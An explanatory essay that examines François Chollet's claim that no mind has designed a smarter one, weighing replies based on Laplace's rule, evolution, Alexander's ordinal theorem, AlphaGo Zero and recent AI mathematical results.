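# Chollet's claim that no mind has designed a smarter mind, and the replies to it

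## What Chollet claimed, and whether the lack of a precedent supports it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines repeatedly design better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic argument for one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people could, and its product could do the same in turn. People would have to build only the first ultraintelligent machine, and Good expected such machines to design the rest.

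Good's argument still frames the debate sixty years later. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) begins with his definition and connects it to the newer phrase "recursive self-improvement", a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. A "seed AI" is the first system able to start such a process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls coining that term in 1998 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a point-by-point answer to Chollet's essay, which rejected the whole idea.

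François Chollet, the engineer who created Keras, a widely used software library for deep learning, wrote the essay in 2017. It circulated under two titles, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and the milder "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", and much depends on whether one reads it as claiming that an intelligence explosion is impossible or only implausible.

### The argument in five steps

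Chollet's reasoning about designers and their products runs as follows.

1. Billions of human brains "have come and gone", and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself.
2. So one person's brain, working alone, "is not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself".
3. Civilization can do what the individual cannot. Chollet means by this the whole system of people, institutions, books, computers and accumulated knowledge, and he expects it to produce superhuman AI over a very long time.
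4. Those superhuman AIs will not be able to design AI greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can".
5. AI systems will therefore contribute to civilization as earlier tools did, and AI will improve only at civilization's pace.

Step 1 is the historical claim, step 2 the incapacity claim, and step 4 the extension to AI. Chollet supports these steps with two further claims. The first is that intelligence depends on its situation, so a better brain in the same body, culture and surroundings gains little. The second is that progress is roughly linear, in science and in other systems that use their own output to improve themselves, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the gains.

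Step 3 grants that superhuman AI can exist. In Good's story, people build the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine then builds the next. Chollet accepts the first event, as the work of centuries and of countless people, but rejects the second. Some readers have missed that he accepts the first. A sympathetic summary, Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, bases a rhetorical question on the incapacity claim: why should anyone who cannot design an intelligence expect to design a machine that can? Chollet would answer that civilization will do it, though no individual will do it alone.

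The extension to AI is the most important step in Chollet's argument, since it is the one that rules out an intelligence explosion. But it rests on the incapacity claim, because he says the AIs will fail on the grounds that "any of us" would fail. His argument therefore depends heavily on how he gets from the fact that nobody has designed a smarter mind to the conclusion that nobody could.

### From "has not" to "cannot"

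Chollet calls his claim that a brain "is not capable" of designing a smarter mind "a purely empirical statement". The lack of a precedent is empirical, but the claim goes well beyond it, because it also covers people who are not born yet, working with tools that do not exist yet.

He does offer a bridge. If a single human could design intelligence, he writes, then "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred". Spelled out, the argument is this: if one person could do it, someone would have done it by now; nobody has; therefore no one person can. That is a valid form of argument, and anyone who grants the historical claim has only the conditional left to dispute. (The historical claim itself depends on what "greater" means, given that people have built machines that beat them at chess and Go. Suppose for now that it is true.)

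The conditional looks weak when applied to other problems. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, called it "a fully general argument against any unsolved problem ever being solved". By 1904, for example, billions of people had lived and died without thinking of special relativity. Chollet's reasoning would have implied that no single mind could find it, since none had, but Einstein published it the next year.

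Chollet might object that hardly any of those billions of people were working on the electrodynamics of moving bodies, but hardly any were trying to design an intelligence either. If every human life counts as a trial, then it is also a trial of every other unsolved problem, and the commenter is right. If only real attempts count, Chollet can distinguish his argument from the absurd ones, but he can no longer count billions of failures. He can count only a far smaller number of attempts, most of them made since the field of AI began in the 1950s.

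The blogger Flo Crivello makes the same complaint in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He writes that everything "had never happened, until it happened for the first time". His example is that one could once have said no human can run 100 metres in under ten seconds, because nobody had done so before Usain Bolt. Jim Hines had already done it in 1968, but the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

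The sprinting example proves less than Crivello wants. In 1960 no human had run 100 metres in under ten seconds, and none had run it in five. But sprinters had been closing in on ten seconds for decades, and nothing known about muscle and bone ruled out another tenth, whereas five seconds would take a different kind of body. Still no one has run it in five, and the inference that no one ever will seems sound. So Crivello is right that the lack of a precedent doesn't establish a limit by itself, but it may well do so together with an explanation of why the limit exists. Chollet's explanation has to come from his theses about situation and linear progress, and the billions of brains add much less to it than the essay suggests.

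Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, objected to the essay's tone as much as its logic. In *Quickies*, a blog post of December 2017, he found "some valuable critiques" in the essay but nothing close to the impossibility claimed in its title. In computer science, he pointed out, an impossibility result requires a proof that covers every possible method, including methods nobody has thought of, and Chollet does not come near that standard. Alan Turing met it in 1936 by proving that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt, rather than by observing that nobody had written one. Aaronson thought Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who forecasts a technological singularity. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, came to the essay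 through Aaronson's post expecting to dislike it, but he agreed with parts of it, though not with the title.

Aaronson's objection is decisive against "impossibility" but much weaker against "implausibility", since nobody needs a theorem to call something unlikely. Chollet's case is strongest when read as a claim about implausibility.

### What billions of failures are worth

Chollet's best answer to these critics is to claim only that designing a smarter mind is very hard, not that it cannot be done. Billions of failures are some evidence of difficulty. Suppose someone proposed that one person in a million, in any age and with any tools, could design a mind smarter than their own. About a hundred billion people have lived, so there should have been about a hundred thousand successes. There have been none, so the record rules that proposal out.

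How much it excludes is a question with a standard, if crude, piece of mathematics behind it. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession deals with repeated trials that share the same unknown chance of success. Before any trials, it treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at

1/(n + 2).

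The rule works as if the count had started with one success and one failure. Yudkowsky, who uses the rule for a different purpose in his reply, gives the example that after four heads and no tails, the chance of tails on the next flip is 1/6, not zero.

The chance of at least one success in a longer run follows by multiplication. The next trial fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the one after fails with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. In the product of m such fractions each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance that all m trials fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

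m/(n + m + 1).

We can count trials in two ways. The first counts every life as a trial. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, which we round to 100 billion. The second counts only people who have tried to design an intelligence with the help of computers, and we assume for illustration that there have been 100,000 of them. The last column below also assumes that 130 million people are born each year and that 10,000 new people a year take up the problem.

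| What counts as a trial | Failures so far (n) | Chance that the next trial succeeds | Chance of a success in n more trials | Chance of a success in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every human life | 100 billion | 1 in 100 billion | about 1/2 | about 2.5% |
| Every person who tried with computers | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1/2 | about 67% |

The fourth column is the same in both rows, and it would be the same for any large n, because when m equals n the formula gives n/(2n + 1), which is very nearly one half. So after any long run of failures, Laplace's rule gives about even odds that a further run of the same length will contain a success. The probability never falls to zero, however long the run. A large number like 100 billion does not settle much by itself, because the result depends on how fast new trials arrive relative to the number of old ones. Births would take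 nearly eight centuries to add another 100 billion trials, while researchers, on the made-up figures, would add another 100,000 in ten years.

The result therefore depends on what we choose to count, which the rule does not specify. The same problem arises in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson applied the rule to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as one failure gives n = 64, and the chance of success in the next 16 years is then 16/81, or about 0.2. He also applied the rule to the first ten years of research, starting with no earlier failures. With one trial a year, it gives a 91% chance of success in that period. For the same ten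 years, the chance is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

A principled, if rough, way to choose is to count a failure as evidence against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made success more likely on that occasion. Suppose the hypothesis is that a gifted person with a large computer could design a greater intelligence. A Bronze Age farmer would have failed to design one whether the hypothesis was true or false, so his failure is no evidence about it. The same goes for almost everyone in the top row of the table.

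Chollet himself supplies the best argument for leaving these people out of the count. To support his thesis about situation, he describes a highly gifted human of 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, could not read or write, and met few intellectual challenges. He says such a person could not realize their potential, which seems right. But then their failure to invent a superhuman mind reflects their circumstances and is very little evidence of what a brain can do in better ones. A reader who accepts that intelligence depends on its situation should therefore count fewer of those billions of brains as trials of the same experiment.

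Davidson ran into a version of this problem when he considered starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. He had by then replaced Laplace's opening assumption with a more cautious one, a 1% chance of success in the first year. With a start date of 1956, this gave an 8.9% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, but with a start date of 5000 BC it gave only 0.22%. He considered the second figure misleading because he had counted a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When he weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 modern ones, and the estimate rose to 5%.

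Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, which is absurdly high for an ambitious invention, and a defender of Chollet could fairly say that this favors the optimist. If the first attempt instead gets one chance in a million, then in the simplest version of Davidson's generalized rule, 100,000 failures lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,100,000. Nearly all of the pessimism in that estimate comes from the starting assumption, which would have to rest on some reason for thinking minds are hard to design.

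A deeper fault of the rule is that it assumes every trial has the same chance of success. Inventors' trials do not, because inventors inherit the tools and knowledge of the people who failed before them. Suppose each generation makes 100,000 attempts, and the chance per attempt starts at one in a billion and grows tenfold with each new generation as tools improve. The chance that the first four generations all fail is then about 89%. An observer who applied Laplace's rule to those 400,000 failures would give the fifth generation a 20% chance of success, but its real chance is about 63%.

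An estimate based on past failures can also overstate the chance of success. This happens if researchers find the easy ideas first and the remaining ones get harder faster than the tools improve. Chollet's remarks about diminishing returns suggest he would expect something like this. Attempts are also not independent, because a thousand researchers who share one mistaken idea have in effect made one attempt. Laplace knew the limits of his rule. After using it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, he immediately added that the chance is far greater for anyone who understands what makes it rise.

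In Chollet's case, too, we would learn more from understanding the process than from counting trials. Evolution is the one process we know of that produced human intelligence, and his billions of trials don't include it.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a conclusion close to Chollet's without relying on the lack of a precedent. The New Yorker published his "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" on 31 March 2021. According to Kristian Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argues that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines the assumptions behind it. The writer Jetse de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that accepts most of the article, attributes to Chiang the view that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilization as a whole and not in individuals. That argument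 works only if civilization has something that a single machine could not have.

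## Whether a designer must be as intelligent as what it produces

The record of failures does not explain why one mind could not design a smarter one, so Chollet needs another reason. A natural candidate is the principle that a maker must be at least as intelligent as whatever it makes. Descartes relied on a similar principle in the *Meditations* (1641), that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. Chollet never states the principle about intelligence, but it would explain both why no individual has designed a smarter mind and how civilization could, because civilization as a whole can do more than any of its members.

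The principle that a designer must be as intelligent as what it produces is false, and evolution is the counterexample. Natural selection works without intelligence or foresight. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. Over about four billion years, this process produced human minds. Families provide smaller counterexamples, since parents often have children more intelligent than themselves; Isaac Newton's father, for example, could not sign his own name.

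Evolution and Newton's parents are not counterexamples to Chollet's historical claim, which concerns intelligent beings that design things. Evolution is not an intelligent being, and Newton's parents did not design him. But both cases show that intelligence can come from something less intelligent, so Chollet can't explain the lack of designed smarter minds by supposing that it never does. He has to explain what is special about designing.

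### From evolution to engineers

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the counterexample into an argument that people can build intelligent machines. It has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concluded that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, unless something like a disaster or a decision not to build it intervenes. His argument depends mostly on its second premise, which he supported by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so people, who have some, should in principle be able to produce comparable intelligence much faster.

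This conclusion extends only to human-level intelligence. Chalmers argued separately that we could go further, because engineers can usually improve a method that works. It is not obvious that biological reproduction can be improved to produce greater intelligence, but machine learning and artificial evolution probably can. He also considered the objection that we can create intelligence up to exactly the human level but no further. This is very close to the incapacity claim Chollet made seven years later, and Chalmers found it not very plausible. Without the principle about makers, a limit at exactly that level does look like an odd coincidence.

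Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet for MIRI uses natural selection to make nearly the converse point, that engineers build things evolution never did. No animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads there, yet people build skyscrapers and cars. The argument from blind evolution is not in that reply, but it appears in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he later wrote with Nate Soares. According to that page, natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding of it, so producing intelligence cannot require understanding it.

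An obvious objection is that evolution had billions of years and a vast number of organisms to work with. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would cost to rerun the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. They started from about 10¹⁹ living insects, gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and added a factor of ten for all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second. To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the computer must also go a billion times faster than life did. Multiplied out, that is

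10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second.

Their estimate ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed a model of the neuron they used. (The low end looks like an error, since their least demanding model gives about 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the day reached 10¹⁶, and they judged that another century of steady growth in computing power would not close the gap.

Much of what evolution did was irrelevant to intelligence. Selection also acted on immune systems and parasites, the same lethal mutations kept recurring, and bigger brains often used more energy than their benefits justified. Engineers could avoid these inefficiencies. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25, and they doubted that the reduction would be enough for anyone to repeat evolution by brute force.

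They were more hopeful about a looser argument. If evolution produced intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem is not extremely hard, and engineers may solve it in some other way. They point out that this assumes engineers are good at finding other ways, which needs support from outside biology.

It also assumes that the luck was not extraordinary, which is hard to check. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Whoever lives on the lucky planet will find that evolution produced their ancestors, just as people will in a universe where intelligence evolves easily. The fact that we evolved therefore seems not to favor either possibility. This is an observation selection effect, which occurs because observers can only find themselves where observers arose.

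The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, an observer should reason as if picked at random from all the observers in some class, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings see a past in which evolution produced intelligence, so seeing that past is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one should also favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be far more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily, so anyone who accepts this assumption becomes practically certain that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

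Someone who accepts only the Self-Sampling Assumption has to look at abilities that evolved outside the human line, since the selection effect does not guarantee those. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use, as crows and elephants did on other branches. So evolving clever animals from ones with primitive nervous systems is probably not exceptionally hard. The earlier steps might still be exceptionally hard, because nervous systems evolved only once, and so might the final step from clever animals to people.

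If intelligence needed many steps that would each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the rare planets that completed them all would tend to finish near the end of their habitable period. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson with seven such steps, only 21% of the successful planets finish as early as Earth did. Earth's timing is therefore also evidence against there having been many more than seven steps.

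Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. They found strong support for it under the Self-Indication Assumption, and a mixed picture with "perhaps moderate support" under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone.

The selection effect doesn't save the principle that a maker must be as intelligent as what it makes, because a single counterexample refutes a universal rule, however unlikely it was. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, something without intelligence produced it there. The improbability matters only if someone uses this case to infer that people can also make something more intelligent than themselves.

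### What counts as designing

An engineer who designs a bridge knows what each part is for. AI developers do not make neural networks that way. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them or more. The developers choose the general form of the function, the data, and a measure of error, called the loss. A computer then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves all the parameters a small step that way, and repeats the process many times. This procedure is gradient descent. Each step replaces the parameters θ with

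θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Nobody chooses the final values, and nobody can yet explain in full how they produce the network's behavior.

Training is a search, as evolution is, although people set its target and following the gradient makes it far less wasteful than random mutation. Chollet's argument therefore has a problem whichever way "design" is defined. If designing a mind requires understanding it, his historical claim may well be true, but it doesn't cover how developers make AI. Someone who could never design a smarter mind in that sense might still train one, and so might an AI. If setting up a successful search is enough, the claim covers AI, but then evolution is a relevant precedent, since it is a search that produced something far more intelligent than itself.

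In a footnote, Chalmers allows that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he reserves the word "creation" for something more direct. That usage is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a person or an AI could also produce a more intelligent system indirectly.

The question is older than the field of AI. The bibliography at ashby.info lists a 1952 paper by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, called "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" Ashby thought it could. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* uses the same example to explain his idea. A programmer who writes down every good move gets a machine that plays no better than the programmer. But the programmer can also build a machine that considers more alternatives, keeps a better record of what worked, and chooses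 faster and better than the programmer, and that machine can beat its designer. In Ashby's general recipe, one part generates alternatives and another selects among them.

The old principle may partly hold for selection, because the designer has to supply a test. This is easy in chess, where the rules determine who has won. But there is no agreed test of general intelligence, and a developer who cannot tell better answers from worse ones has no basis for selecting. Still, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that two large numbers are the factors of a third, even if they could never have found them. In natural selection, the only test was whether organisms left descendants. A designer needs some way to recognize improvement, but that is a much weaker requirement than being as intelligent as the product.

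### Alexander's theorem

The principle that a designer must be at least as intelligent as what it produces has a rigorous defense if designing something means fully understanding it. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the mathematician Samuel Alexander (2019) proved that a designer who knows enough about its machine must rank above it on one measure of intelligence.

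The agents in his proof are highly idealized. Each is cut off from the outside world and has forever to state what it knows. Everything it states is true, it draws every logical consequence of what it knows, and a computer program could list all its statements.

Alexander measures these agents with ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first ordinal greater than every whole number, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and beyond. He uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only names of ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all of those ordinals. So a program that prints the name of 0 names 1, and a program that forever prints the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on names ω. Naming larger and larger ordinals keeps requiring new ideas, and Alexander conjectures that each new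 idea takes more intelligence than the last. He defines an agent's level as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal the agent can name, counting only names the agent knows are genuine.

Now suppose that A designs B, knows B's code, and knows that everything B states is true.

1. From B's code, A can write a program P that prints every program B knows to name an ordinal.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything P prints really does name an ordinal.
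3. A also knows the rule that a program which prints only names of ordinals is itself such a name. So A knows that P names an ordinal.
4. That ordinal is the smallest one greater than all those B can name, which is B's level by definition. A can name it, so A's level is higher.

If B can name only the whole numbers, for example, its level is ω. A can then name ω, so A's level is at least ω + 1. B cannot reach A's level by applying the same reasoning to itself, because no such agent can know both its own code and its own truthfulness, as the logician William Reinhardt had already shown.

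Another result holds even if one rejects ordinals as a measure of intelligence. There can be no infinite chain of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends. Alexander also answers the objection that B might learn new things after A has built it. He replies that B has made only finitely many observations at any moment, so someone could tell A what they were. He concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, even given sufficiently advanced AI.

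Alexander's measure of intelligence gives level 0 to a program that beats everyone at chess but has no knowledge of ordinals. It also ignores speed, because it assumes agents have unlimited time to think. Alexander compares it to an IQ test and accepts that any such measure has limits. A designer could rank above its machine on this scale and still do worse than the machine at nearly everything else.

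The proof assumes that the designer knows the machine to be truthful, and this assumption fails for trained networks. Developers cannot interpret a network's parameters, but they have them on file, and the proof requires no interpretation. An idealized designer could carry out step 1 with a program that runs the network. The proof fails at step 2, because testing can show that a network is usually right about problems of the kind the developers tried, but not that everything it will ever state is true. One false entry in P's output could mean that P names no ordinal at all. So a designer may be able to build a machine above its own level, but only by giving up certainty that everything the machine states is true.

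Designers who collaborate may not know the full code of what they build. Alexander imagines two systems that each write part of a new machine and keep that part secret from the other. Neither can write P, so the theorem does not stop their joint product from outranking them both. This resembles Chollet's view that civilization builds what no individual could. But the theorem depends on how much the designers know, not how many there are, so a designer working alone can also escape it by training a machine that it cannot fully vouch for.

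## Whether machines that outperform their makers count as smarter

People have built machines that beat them at difficult intellectual tasks. If beating its designer at such tasks is enough to make a machine more intelligent, Chollet's historical claim was false long before he wrote his essay.

The best-known early case is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Nobody on the team that built it could have beaten Kasparov. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and IBM's engineers had worked with grandmasters and put a lot of human chess knowledge into it, including a library of openings. One could still say that it was human chess knowledge plus speed. That is much harder to say of a Go program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented twenty years later.

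### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Earlier versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what they gave it: the rules (including scoring), a neural network whose structure matches the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference.

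For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. The parameters start out random, so the first games are random too. Training then repeats a cycle.

1. Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It favors moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried. This search yields new move probabilities π, which are usually much better than p.
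2. The program plays both sides of the game to the end, choosing moves according to π. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The loss is (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of 25,000 training games.

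Searching improves on the network's first guesses, and training builds the improvement into the network, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that in 2016 had defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialized chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

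They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred previously unknown variations. It was slow to master "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn almost at once.

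Chollet argued that if the brain were what mainly limits problem-solving, people with extremely high IQs would be solving the great outstanding problems, and they are not. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky concluded that the best human performance is no guide to the best a machine can do. He argued that no human, not even the mathematician John von Neumann, could have reinvented the play of Go alone and then crushed the best masters, whereas AlphaGo Zero did it in three days.

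Chollet's other conclusion, about civilization, seems to need the premise that no single agent can get much further with a problem on its own than civilization has. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue had already refuted this, but AlphaGo Zero is the better counterexample because it learned Go without the knowledge people had built up over thousands of years. Chollet could reply that civilization supplied the chips and the learning algorithm, which is true, but the premise is about how far a single agent can get once it has such tools.

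Yudkowsky went further and saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass the human grasp of scientific investigation in the same way. One possible reason is that AlphaGo Zero was given complete rules, which let it play millions of games inside a computer and learn for certain who had won each. Nobody can write down the rules of human biology that completely, and finding out whether a drug works takes months or years with real patients. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, were more cautious and hoped to use similar techniques on "other structured problems", such as protein folding. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go than medicine is, since a computer can check a proof or run a program.

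### Whether any intelligence is general

Chollet's essay used Go programs as examples of how specialized AI was. He argued that all intelligence is specialized, with an octopus specialized in being an octopus and a human in being human. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of that theorem in 1997. They showed that every method of searching for a solution does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose we predict coin flips and treat all eight possible sequences of three flips as equally likely. If the first two flips are heads, one remaining sequence ends in heads and the other in tails, so any rule for predicting the third flip has an even chance of being right. The same holds after a thousand heads in a row. A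 rule that does better than chance on some sequences must do worse on others.

Aaronson, whose reaction Yudkowsky quotes, thought that citing this theorem to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". The theorem averages over all possible problems, and nearly all of those have no pattern, so experience is useless for solving them. The problems people actually face are full of patterns. For example, electrons had the same charge when astronauts reached the Moon as they had on Earth. A method that finds patterns can therefore beat guessing on a huge range of these problems, and it loses little on the few that have none.

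Yudkowsky makes the point by ranking predictors of coin flips. The lowest always gives heads a 73% chance. The next, Laplace's rule, learns the frequency of heads from the flips so far. A person ranks higher still, also looking for patterns in the order of the flips. The table shows roughly what chance of heads each would give after several hundred flips.

| What produces the flips | Fixed guess | Laplace's rule | Pattern-finding person |
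|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 73% | 7% | 7% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated forever | 73% | 33% | Almost 100% or 0%, depending on the place in the cycle |
| A fair coin | 73% | 50% | 50% |

The fixed guess does better only during the first couple of hundred flips of the first coin, while the other two predictors are still learning. Otherwise each predictor does about as well as the one below it, and in some cases far better. That gives a clear sense in which one predictor is more general than another, even though none of them beats chance across all possible sequences. Humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense, which is why humans have been able to travel to the Moon.

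Chollet is right that every learner depends on assumptions that could fail in some other world. Yudkowsky also grants that a general learner needs some experience before it can master a particular problem. But the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't establish how much, and a need for three days of practice would affect an intelligence explosion very differently than a need for thirty years.

### Three meanings of "smarter"

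Chollet's view of intelligence creates a difficulty for his own historical claim. The blog Morning Coffee quotes the essay's broadest version of the claim, that no human or other known intelligent entity "has ever designed anything smarter than itself". This requires comparing the designer with the product. If intelligence makes sense only relative to a particular problem, the comparison has to name the problem, and the claim is false for chess and Go. If Chollet means something broader, he has to accept that some minds are more generally capable than others. But then the theorem gives no reason to think AI can't be more generally capable than people.

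"Smarter" could mean at least three things.

If "smarter" means better at one task, the historical claim is false, and one person's work is enough to refute it. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned checkers, and in 1959 he reported that such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Chollet can hardly have meant "smarter" in this sense, since even a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than the people who designed it.

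A machine could count as smarter than its makers if it were better than them at most tasks people care about. By this standard, Chollet's claim was true when he made it in 2017, because no machine came close. Today the answer depends on which tasks one counts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. It would be hard to find one person who could do all of that. But the models can't nurse a patient or rewire a house by themselves. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are general but uneven (cited in Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

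*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. On that view, a capable AI will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and such failures alone don't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent result on one kind of test doesn't show that it has such intelligence either. So the claim is undecided on this second meaning. It is probably false for work done at a keyboard and still true if one includes everything people do with their hands.

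**Better at learning new tasks.** Chollet proposed this meaning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to master new tasks, given what it knew at the start. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data. For example, a professional who played five games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 91,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played more than fifty times as many in its first three days. By this measure, AlphaGo Zero was far less intelligent than the people it could beat, and the claim that no mind had designed a smarter one was true in 2017.

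### The results of 2026

Two mathematical results from late 2026 challenge Chollet's claim much more than chess and Go did. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method's worst-case time grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes this with a method whose running time has an exponent that falls below every fixed fraction of n as n grows. One of the company's Claude models found the core of the method with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis.

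The other result settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that Anthropic posted a five-page paper in December 2026 with a counterexample that another Claude model had found.

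On these problems the machines outdid every mathematician who had tried, not only the people who built them. That doesn't settle whether they are smarter in general, since a mathematician who solves a famous problem isn't necessarily smarter than everyone who failed at it. Mathematics is a far broader field than Go, but computers can check its answers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI field's claims, expected OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to do best in such "verifiable domains". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but thought the key question was how robust its abilities are.

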